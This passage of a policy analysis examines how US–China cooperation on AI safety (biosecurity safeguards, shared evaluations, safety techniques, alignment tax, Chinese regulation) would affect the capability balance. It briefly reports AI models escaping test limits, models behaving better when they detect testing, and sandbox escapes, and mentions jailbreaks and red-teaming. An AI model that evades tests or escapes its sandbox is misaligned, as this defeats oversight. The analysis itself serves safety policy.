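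Under the package of safeguards, frontier models would have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Major economies would also require DNA makers to screen orders and customers. In the influenza scenario, AI added 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the package removed 0.85 of them, about nine-tenths. The published results don't include a separate figure for each safeguard.

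OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, at least five years before most of the experts expected AI to do so. Given that result, their forecasts, taken literally, put the risk for 2028 at 1.5 percent.

A laboratory trial soon suggested that such tests could exaggerate the practical danger. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to try tasks involved in building a harmless virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use the internet and leading AI models without some of their safety filters, while the others had the internet alone. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

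The trial had too few successes to rule out a real benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

Forecasters had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 of them for predictions before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. After seeing the results, the group lowered its median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent.

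These forecasts show which developments informed people think would change the risk, and roughly by how much. They don't measure how often epidemics will happen. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents, which chatbot filters would not prevent.

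A trial of novices using models from mid-2025 also reveals little about what trained biologists could do with the models of December 2026. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that scientists have since used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defense before the capability advances further. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews how far tests of AI models still are from estimating real-world risk.

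### Whether the most effective safeguards are the least neutral

The package in the 2025 study combined DNA screening, which is nearly neutral, with closed weights, which would hurt Chinese companies most. The package's large benefit therefore doesn't show whether DNA screening alone would be enough. The table gives three invented ways to divide the benefit between the two measures, all consistent with the experts' forecast of 0.4 percent. Each measure is assumed to remove a fixed share of the risk added by AI, whether or not the other is in place.

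| Which part does more | DNA screening alone | Closed weights and jailbreak protection alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 0.44% | 0.97% | 0.4% |
| Both equally | 0.61% | 0.61% | 0.4% |
| Closed weights and jailbreak protection | 0.97% | 0.44% | 0.4% |

In the top row, the two governments could get nearly all the benefit without any measures on open models. In the bottom row, DNA screening alone would leave more than twice as much risk as the full package. There is good reason to expect screening to provide much of the protection in biology, because it applies whichever model an attacker used, including models that people have already downloaded. AI-designed sequences that escape the screening lists would weaken that argument.

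Filters and customer checks, by contrast, are useful only until open models catch up, which took an average of four months in early 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack and a filter stops 90 of them. Once an equally capable open model is available, all 100 can use that instead. Limits on open release could extend that time, but perhaps not by much if other developers can reproduce the model. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the example of Boltz-1, an open competitor to Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1 appeared six months after AlphaFold 3 with comparable abilities and took a quarter of the computing power to train.

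The conflict between safety and neutrality is sharper for cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't have to order anything comparable to DNA. The main protection is to repair software before attackers have a model that can find its flaws. Delaying the release of the most capable hacking models' weights by a few months could therefore be valuable, but it would mostly hurt Chinese developers. They could sell hosted access in the meantime, but many don't have enough chips to provide it, and some customers won't send their data to a Chinese server.

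Washington could partly compensate for that by giving Chinese defenders early warning of flaws that American models find in widely used software. This would improve China's security without giving its laboratories chips, weights or training methods. MacCarthy and Schonander would object to offering the warnings in exchange for delays in releasing weights. Under their approach, the US could share the warnings anyway and let Chinese companies decide how long to hold back their weights.

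## Shared evaluations and safety research

American and Chinese laboratories face some of the same technical problems. Since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have also been found to act outside the intended limits of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Researchers in both countries want to know how to build a test environment that a capable agent can't leave.

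Sharing safety knowledge can also make a rival's models stronger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful. Researchers call such a side effect a capability externality. A joint project is balance-neutral only if its capability externalities are small or help both countries about equally.

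### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working with a rival:

- The work could advance the global frontier by making the most capable AI systems more capable.
- It could advance the rival in particular, through the results or through knowledge and resources that the rival gains along the way.
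- It could expose sensitive information about other technologies. Experts who study how AI might attack a power grid, for example, may have to describe the grid's weaknesses.
- It could give the rival a way to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides write together.

Only the second of these is, by definition, a shift in the capability balance. A discovery that helped both countries equally would speed up AI development but leave the ratio of their capabilities unchanged.

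Bucknall and colleagues then rated four areas of research for each risk.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
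| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Any agreed limit on AI development would need such methods. These methods reveal little about how to build a better model if both sides agree in advance which claims to check. However, inspectors might learn about a data center's security, and a rival could plant a flaw in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

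Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know. Governments sometimes steer international standards toward their own interests, but this gives them a commercial advantage more than a gain in AI capability.

Shared infrastructure includes computers and research software. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train more capable models, though partners might notice. Simple testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, is less risky. Evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how it behaves, are harder to share because the best ones depend on expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks and on techniques that improve a model's performance.

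The differences between the areas are modest, and no rating is above moderate. The ratings are the judgments of 22 researchers at Western institutions, and Chinese experts might rate the risks differently. Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate each area's benefits. Evaluations could still be worth their higher risk, because a government that does not know what a model can do will struggle to choose safeguards for it.

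### Where a shared test can leak

If American and Chinese experts jointly test whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, useful information can leak at each step: writing the questions, getting access to the model, drawing out its best performance and comparing the scores.

Test questions may themselves contain dangerous knowledge. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) would let the two countries discuss how to organize a red team (a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave), but not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

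A developer that sees test questions can train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tester who uses a company's ordinary online interface sends the company every question in readable form. The paper cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models. Testers can keep their questions private with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines. China's leading models are mostly open and America's are mostly closed, so American testers can usually hide their questions from Chinese developers, but Chinese testers can't hide theirs from American developers.

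Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as better prompts and scaffolds (software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work), are more valuable to a rival than most evaluation questions. They often improve the model for other purposes as well. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers later added it to their models' standing instructions.

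*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and file reading. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, excluding runs affected by a software fault, and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The simplest scaffold used a different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference for Opus. No scaffold was best for every model, so an American technique might help a Chinese model less than the model it was designed for.

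Testers may not need their best scaffolds to study a model's behavior. Starace cites an experiment on six frontier models in which the scaffold had little effect on safety scores as long as the question format stayed the same. If this also holds for deception and resistance to shutdown, the two countries could test for those without exchanging their most valuable techniques. Testing for the most harm a model could do would still require those techniques.

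More detailed scores reveal more. On a test of 100 questions, a pass or fail gives the developer one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A total score gives at most 6.7 bits, and separate marks for every question give up to 100. The developer can use the separate marks to see which skills to train. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a numerical test of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to build a model with that ability. Even a pass or fail can do this if the developer is allowed to repeat the test after every small change.

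Access to the model is a smaller problem if the tester can only ask questions. A test with 1,000 questions, each asked ten times, yields 10,000 answers. That is less than 0.1 percent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic says three Chinese companies used to copy Claude's abilities. Access to the weights would be much more serious, because a tester could steal or tamper with the whole model. Testing an unreleased model would also show a rival how far ahead the developer was.

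Bucknall and colleagues use the Open Skies Treaty as a comparison. It limited a similar kind of leak by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Testers could likewise agree beforehand on the number of questions, the type of access and the detail of the results.

### Designs that share less

The two governments don't have to write or run a test together. They could keep more of the work private, but each side would then find it harder to check the other's results.

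| Design | What each side shares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods with private tests | How it designs, runs and scores tests | Different questions can give different results |
| Exchanged summaries | Its general findings about a danger | The other side can't check them |
| Parallel testing of the same released models | Its overall results | Neither side learns about unreleased models |

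OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to parallel testing in 2025, when each ran its internal tests on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The United States and China could do parallel testing most easily with Chinese open-weight models, because both could run identical copies in private. If American testers got a model to complete 60 percent of a set of tasks and Chinese testers got it to complete only 40 percent of a similar set, the Chinese testers would learn that better techniques might exist, but not what they were.

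Special hardware could make test results easier to check without revealing much else. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer and the tester each check a signed record of the software inside, then load the model and the questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall results. Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way, using private safety questions and an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. That trial used the old model GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

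An enclave protects the secrets inside it unless the chip maker and the cloud company work together to break it. In the Gemini test, both companies were American, so Beijing would have to believe that Washington couldn't compel them to cooperate. Washington would have the same concern about a Chinese chip in a Chinese data center. A company could also submit a safer model for testing than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford 2025) proposes a public registry of signed results so that users can check whether they are dealing with the audited model. The paper's prototype used Meta's open model Llama 3.1. Agents that need the open internet would be harder to test in an enclave, because enclaves protect secrets by blocking outgoing data.

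For now, common methods are the easiest starting point. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, to make their results more comparable. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on an October event where James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, considered standards and guidelines more realistic than arms control. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found strong or moderate agreement on several subjects, including transparency and reliability. The documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump returned to office, so American agreement may have weakened since.

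Chinese researchers already know many of the methods that Americans might share, so sharing them would affect the balance less. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that Chinese laboratories had not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous abilities. Sharing methods might therefore spread good practice to more Chinese companies without teaching the best Chinese researchers much.

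### AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials and experts would meet to exchange warnings about new threats and ways to test for them. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are unlikely for now and would treat them as a bonus.

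The meetings would also show each government what the other was doing about safety. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. Officials can often tell from a technical conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, so they would not have to trust each other's promises. This evidence is useful, but a government can understand a danger well and still accept it.

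Sheehan would not let China trade safety work for looser chip controls, because he thinks a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do the work badly. He also expects each country to learn from the other, since American research on frontier safety is longer established and China has four years of experience with mandatory registration and testing of models.

Sheehan's proposal contains almost no obligations, so it can shift the balance only through what each side learns. One government could listen carefully and share little without breaking any promise. To address this, Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that, for example, makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

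The effect of the 2 percent depends on who lacked the technique. Suppose that without the exchange, US capability would be 100 and China's would be 40, in made-up units.

| Who gains the technique | United States | China | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country (baseline) | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2.50 |
| Both countries | 102 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 2.50 |
| Only China | 100 | 40.8 | 59.2 | 2.45 |
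| Only the United States | 102 | 40 | 62 | 2.55 |

With a tolerance of 5 units on the gap and 5 percent on the ratio, the exchange is neutral in every row. But small gains add up. If the United States shared three techniques that only China lacked, the ratio would fall by nearly 6 percent, to 2.36, and after ten it would be 2.05. Officials would therefore have to judge the exchanges together. They would also have to estimate when China would have found each technique by itself, because the shift would last only until then.

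The result also depends on what the 2 percent measures. If a technique that only China lacked raised Chinese benchmark scores by 2 percent, it would close about two-thirds of the 3 percent gap that China Daily reported in October. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 2 percent of Qwen3-Max's score of 145 is 2.9 points, or about two and a half months of frontier progress. But if the technique were equivalent to 2 percent more computing power, it would hardly affect an American advantage of 9 to 12 times. Sheehan's numbers are only an illustration, but to apply his rule, officials would need to express the capability gain in months of progress or computing power rather than as a percentage of a benchmark score.

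Some safety techniques also affect how widely people use AI. Bucknall and colleagues note that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment. If Chinese commanders were avoiding a model because it made unpredictable mistakes, a technique that prevented those mistakes might add only 2 percent to its test scores but greatly increase its military use. American officials could reasonably refuse to share such a technique even if it passed Sheehan's test.

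### What "25 percent safer" could mean

A safety gain is even harder to measure. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 20 of 100 harmful requests, and a new technique reduces that to 15. Dangerous answers fall by 25 percent, but safe answers rise by about 6 percent, from 80 to 85. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one dangerous answer falls from 89 to 80 percent, a relative drop of about 10 percent. The same technique makes the model 25, 6 or 10 percent safer, depending on the measure.

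The tests may also measure general capability rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a technique could raise a safety score just by making a model more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a checklist where researchers explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities. The checklist can catch obvious cases, but researchers who want to share or publish a technique have a reason to answer in its favor.

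A controlled comparison would be better evidence. Researchers could apply the technique to one copy of an open model, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the same safety and capability tests. They could then subtract the safety gain that normally comes with greater capability. For example, if the modified copy did 25 percent better on the safety test and 2 percent better on the capability test, and models that are 2 percent more capable usually do 5 percent better on safety, about 20 of the 25 percent would come from the technique itself. Each country could repeat the experiment with its own private questions.

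The comparison could still mislead if the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. At the October event, Sheehan named such models as a good subject for technical exchanges, along with sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test agents. Better sandboxes are promising to share because they protect everyone outside the test. Sharing them could also advance AI capabilities, since developers train agents in closed environments too, but describing a flaw that let an agent escape would contribute little to training.

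Even a reliable safety score would not measure how much the technique reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so officials should not treat 25 to 2 as an exchange rate by which a large enough safety gain justifies any capability gain. They could first reject techniques that would shift the balance beyond the tolerance, then share those of the remaining techniques with the strongest evidence of a safety benefit. Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing if a technical exchange seems too risky.

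### When the United States shared nuclear safety devices

Governments have shared safety technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this and later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues conclude from his history that sharing made sense because both countries would benefit from preventing an accidental escalation and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

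The United States withheld help when China sought it with such devices in the 1990s, despite a shared interest in preventing accidents. By then the technology was more complex and more closely tied to the weapon's design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Ding's finding that complex safety technologies require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

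Ding's distinction is useful for AI. An American expert could explain in a few pages how to organize a red team or why a model might behave differently during a test. Showing a Chinese laboratory how to monitor an agent inside an American company's systems would reveal much more about those systems. The first kind of exchange could begin now, but the second would require trust that the two governments lack.

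But a technique that makes an AI model more reliable can also make it more capable, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the explosion larger. Nuclear engineers also had a working device to share. Sheehan notes that even leading AI scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so much of what the two countries could exchange is unfinished research.

AI safety knowledge is also harder to withhold than nuclear weapons designs, which governments kept secret, because companies and universities publish much of their safety research. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign coauthors for American researchers. Refusing to discuss published methods would therefore give the United States little advantage, though it could still protect unpublished techniques and test questions.

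Trust between technical experts can also fade. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint center for nuclear security outside Beijing, but strategic competition has since derailed their official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026). Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026. AI researchers have no comparable joint center, which is another reason to start with methods they can explain on paper.

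## Safety requirements that cost capability

Some safety measures make an AI model less capable, more expensive to run or slower to reach customers. Researchers call this the alignment tax, or safety tax. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax to the loss of all performance. With no tax, developers would lose nothing by making a system safe, so they would have no reason to release an unsafe one.

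A safety requirement that reduces capability can still be balance-neutral if it holds both countries back about equally. The type of loss matters because each type mainly affects a different metric.

| Form of the tax | Example | Metric it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | A model solves fewer math problems after safety training | Best-model capability |
| Extra computing per answer | A second program checks everything the model writes | Capacity to run agents |
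| Refused legitimate requests | A filter blocks a chemistry student's harmless question | Adoption |
| Diverted staff and computing power | Researchers build safety tests instead of improving the next model | Best-model capability, some months later |
| Delay before release | A finished model waits for test results | Best released model |

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, proposes measuring the performance a model loses when it is made safer, called an alignment tax, by the extra computing power needed to recover it. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its earlier performance, the tax is 100 percent. This unit suits governments that already count chips. It can't cover every loss, since more computing power doesn't help a customer whose question a filter has blocked.

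The tax can also be negative, meaning that safety work makes a model more useful. The post's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human ratings to follow instructions. Testers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, though the comparison didn't count the usefulness lost when a model refuses requests. Companies would do this kind of safety work without an agreement, so requiring it would barely change either country's progress.

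Ordinary training may produce some safety benefits as a side effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tested whether rewarding models for answers a computer can check also makes their written reasoning easier to monitor. It sometimes did, but the link between capability and monitorability was weak and varied from model to model. One small model that was easy to monitor also lost a good deal of performance.

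### Safety training and reasoning scores

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) published the best-known measurement of the tax on reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. They trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two sets of responses, DirectRefusal, which had a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which had long reasoning before the answer. Huang and colleagues then tested the model on three sets of math and science problems and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

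| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on the SafeChain dataset instead halved harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

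The result varied with the model. On the science questions alone, SafeChain lowered the score of a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 by only 1 point, and the model's harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost little because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model and resembled its reasoning.

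These figures are weak evidence about frontier models. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and came after all the other training, whereas a large developer can mix safety examples with reasoning problems and adjust the mix for months. The SafeChain paper had reported that its training data improved reasoning on some tests.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several methods, including one that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) defines the tax as how far a model's reasoning performance falls below its level before safety training. Its method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult training examples, and finally rewards the model for results a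 computer can verify.

Surveys disagree about whether making a model safer must reduce its capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss as inevitable and notes that the fixes it reviewed still left a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence does not justify assuming an unavoidable loss, because the studies measure different things, and recommends testing safety and usefulness together. The second view fits the results better. With the same 1,000 SafeChain examples, the loss on science questions ranged from 1 to 8 points, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the method. An agreement should therefore set the required safety result and let each company find the method that loses the least capability.

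Even then, the capability loss might differ between the countries. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) finds that safety training reduces capability more in some languages than in others. It compares models with and without safety training in the same language, which separates the effect of the training from the model's existing weakness in that language. If safety training reduced answer quality more in Chinese than in English, a common standard would hold back Chinese companies more in their home market.

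### The cost of filters and data screening

Filters on hosted models now take much less computing power to run than they used to. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These filters added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

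A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a replacement. A very small program first checks the internal signals that the model has already computed while writing its answer. It sends only suspicious conversations to a larger filter that uses more compute. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of conversations. It was also harder to defeat than the earlier systems.

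The new system needs one-fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate design, which needed about 50 percent more than the first generation. The first generation's overhead was 23.7 percent, so the new system's would be about 0.9 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the filters protected different models.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They used keywords to select about 8 percent of the documents, then used a small AI classifier to flag those containing knowledge related to biological threats. The screening used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

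Screening training data matters for the US–China balance because the safeguard stays in a model after people download it. Further training restored the missing knowledge in the biological model Evo, but O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards. A requirement to screen training data would therefore burden Chinese companies less than a requirement to keep weights private, because they could still release their models.

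It would also protect less, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. No defense in the study withstood an attack that combined such information with further training. The models would also be less useful to biologists, since the missing documents include material that is useful for legitimate research. The models in the study were small, and a frontier model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

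### When both countries pay the same tax

Safety requirements that reduce both countries' capability by the same percentage preserve the ratio between them, just as equal percentage cuts do. If filters use 1 percent of each country's computing power, the American advantage stays at 9 to 12 times.

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. Suppose, for illustration, that an American developer has $1 billion to spend on a model and a Chinese rival has $400 million. If each must spend $20 million on safety tests, the tests take 2 percent of the American budget and 5 percent of the Chinese one. The ratio of the American company's remaining budget to the Chinese company's rises from 2.5 to 2.58, or about 3 percent, which is within a tolerance of 5 percent. If each company had to spend $50 million, the ratio would rise about 9 percent, to 2.71, and the requirement would favor the United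 States.

Much of the work of making models safe is fixed in this way. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* estimates that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT did not depend on the model's size, so a model a tenth of the size would have needed a similar effort. Governments could reduce the advantage that fixed costs give large developers by publishing test software that any company can use.

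The same percentage overhead can also affect two countries unequally if one finds it harder to replace the lost capacity. With the original 23.7 percent overhead, a company could serve only 81 percent as many customers with the same chips. An American company could buy more chips to compensate, but export controls would make that harder for a Chinese one. At an overhead of 1 percent, the loss is too small to matter.

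Uneven enforcement favors the side that enforces less strictly. Suppose only the leader complies, and its capability, measured in useful work, doubles every 12 months. A one-time capability loss of 1 percent would set it back about five days, a loss of 5 percent just under a month, and a loss of 20 percent almost four months.

Companies have little reason to accept much of this tax voluntarily. Leike's post suggests that even a 10 percent tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled competitors that divide their spending between safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them compete. They found that subsidizing a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals could often be harmful. A government therefore can't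 assume that subsidizing its own companies will make the race safer, even if they are more careful than their rivals.

American officials have taken the fear of uneven rules seriously. On May 21, 2026, Trump postponed an executive order to set up a voluntary system for companies to share advanced models with the government up to 90 days before release, according to TechRound. Lawfare quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order, and Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks believes regulation would make the United States fall behind. The order Trump signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days and kept the system voluntary.

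Sacks's argument leaves out the rules that Chinese companies already follow. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, pointed out that Chinese AI companies grew rapidly after Beijing regulated AI. They might have grown faster without the rules, but their growth shows that mandatory testing and rapid progress can coexist.

### What China's rules already cost its companies

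China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public but exempt research and internal tools (Hogue-Spears, *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*). A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government before launch.

As part of the filing, companies give regulators test accounts before releasing a model, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. If the regulators dislike the model's behavior, the company retrains it and tries again. No company formally fails, but some can spend a long time repeating this process.

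A national standard in force since November 2025 details what companies should prepare. The main figures below come from its translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

| What the company prepares | Minimum size | Standard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000, with weekly updates | Cover 17 types of risk |
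| Questions that test the model's answers | 2,000, with monthly updates | At least 90 percent of sampled answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with monthly updates | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
| Sensitive questions it should answer | 500, with monthly updates | The model refuses no more than 5 percent |

The requirement in the last row limits the loss of capability, because companies can't pass the test with a model that refuses everything. Its 5 percent limit can't be compared with the 0.05 percent for Anthropic's filters, because the Chinese questions deliberately touch on subjects such as history, religion and the political system, while most ordinary conversations do not.

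These requirements take up companies' staff time and cause delays. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a *Financial Times* interview with an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who said the company failed its first audit for unclear reasons and passed the second after "a bit of guessing and adjusting". Specialized agencies now coach companies for the test, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Zhipu warned investors of a substantial compliance burden when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026).

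The length of the delay is uncertain. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a consultancy's guide, says that the simpler algorithm filing takes up to 40 working days. The full assessment of a model could take longer. A company may also have to repeat it, since AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* advises that changing a model's weights is much more likely to require a full filing than changing its prompts. Preparation can shorten the delay. Baidu released its Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the 2023 rules took effect.

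The number of approvals suggests that the system delays companies more often than it stops them. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed the national filing in 2025. Digital Policy Alert reported that the total had reached 796 by the end of February 2026, and that another 481 applications built on approved models had completed a simpler registration. The government doesn't publish how many services gave up or are still waiting.

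Rules can also lead companies to withdraw products. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that some major platforms suspended their humanlike role-play features after new rules required them to identify users at risk of emotional dependence.

Beijing has avoided the requirements that would most hold back its AI companies. Draft rules from 2023 would have required all training data to comply with Chinese censorship, which would have set companies back by months, according to The New York Times. The final rules focused on what models generate for the public. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

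Together, the rules probably delay each of a Chinese company's major public releases by some weeks and require a permanent compliance staff, but they take little research time. The chip restrictions look more burdensome because they threaten to slow training, as The News International reported, whereas companies register a model only after building it.

These costs are already part of the baseline, so an agreement on testing before release would shift the balance only through the costs it added. Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could extend its existing assessment to dangerous capabilities by issuing new standards, without a new legal system. A binding requirement would be a larger change for American companies, but government action has already delayed some of their releases. In June 2026 export controls kept Anthropic's newest models from most users for 18 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6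 to trusted partners for 13 days at the government's request.

Chinese companies would still have to do new safety work. The 2025 standard lists 31 types of risk, from subversion to age discrimination, but does not name loss of control or help with biological weapons. The present burden on Chinese companies therefore comes mostly from requirements on censorship, consumer protection and privacy. If negotiators counted that burden as an equal contribution to preventing catastrophe, American companies would take on most of the new burden, and Chinese models would be hardly any safer against the worst dangers.

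The Chinese baseline could also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Beijing has alternated between control and growth, depending on how it saw China's technological and economic position. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would require companies to register before sending certain AI technologies abroad. Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gained the right to release open models and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Registration seems quick for leading companies, but it gives officials another chance to delay a release.

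### Stopping to test at a set capability level

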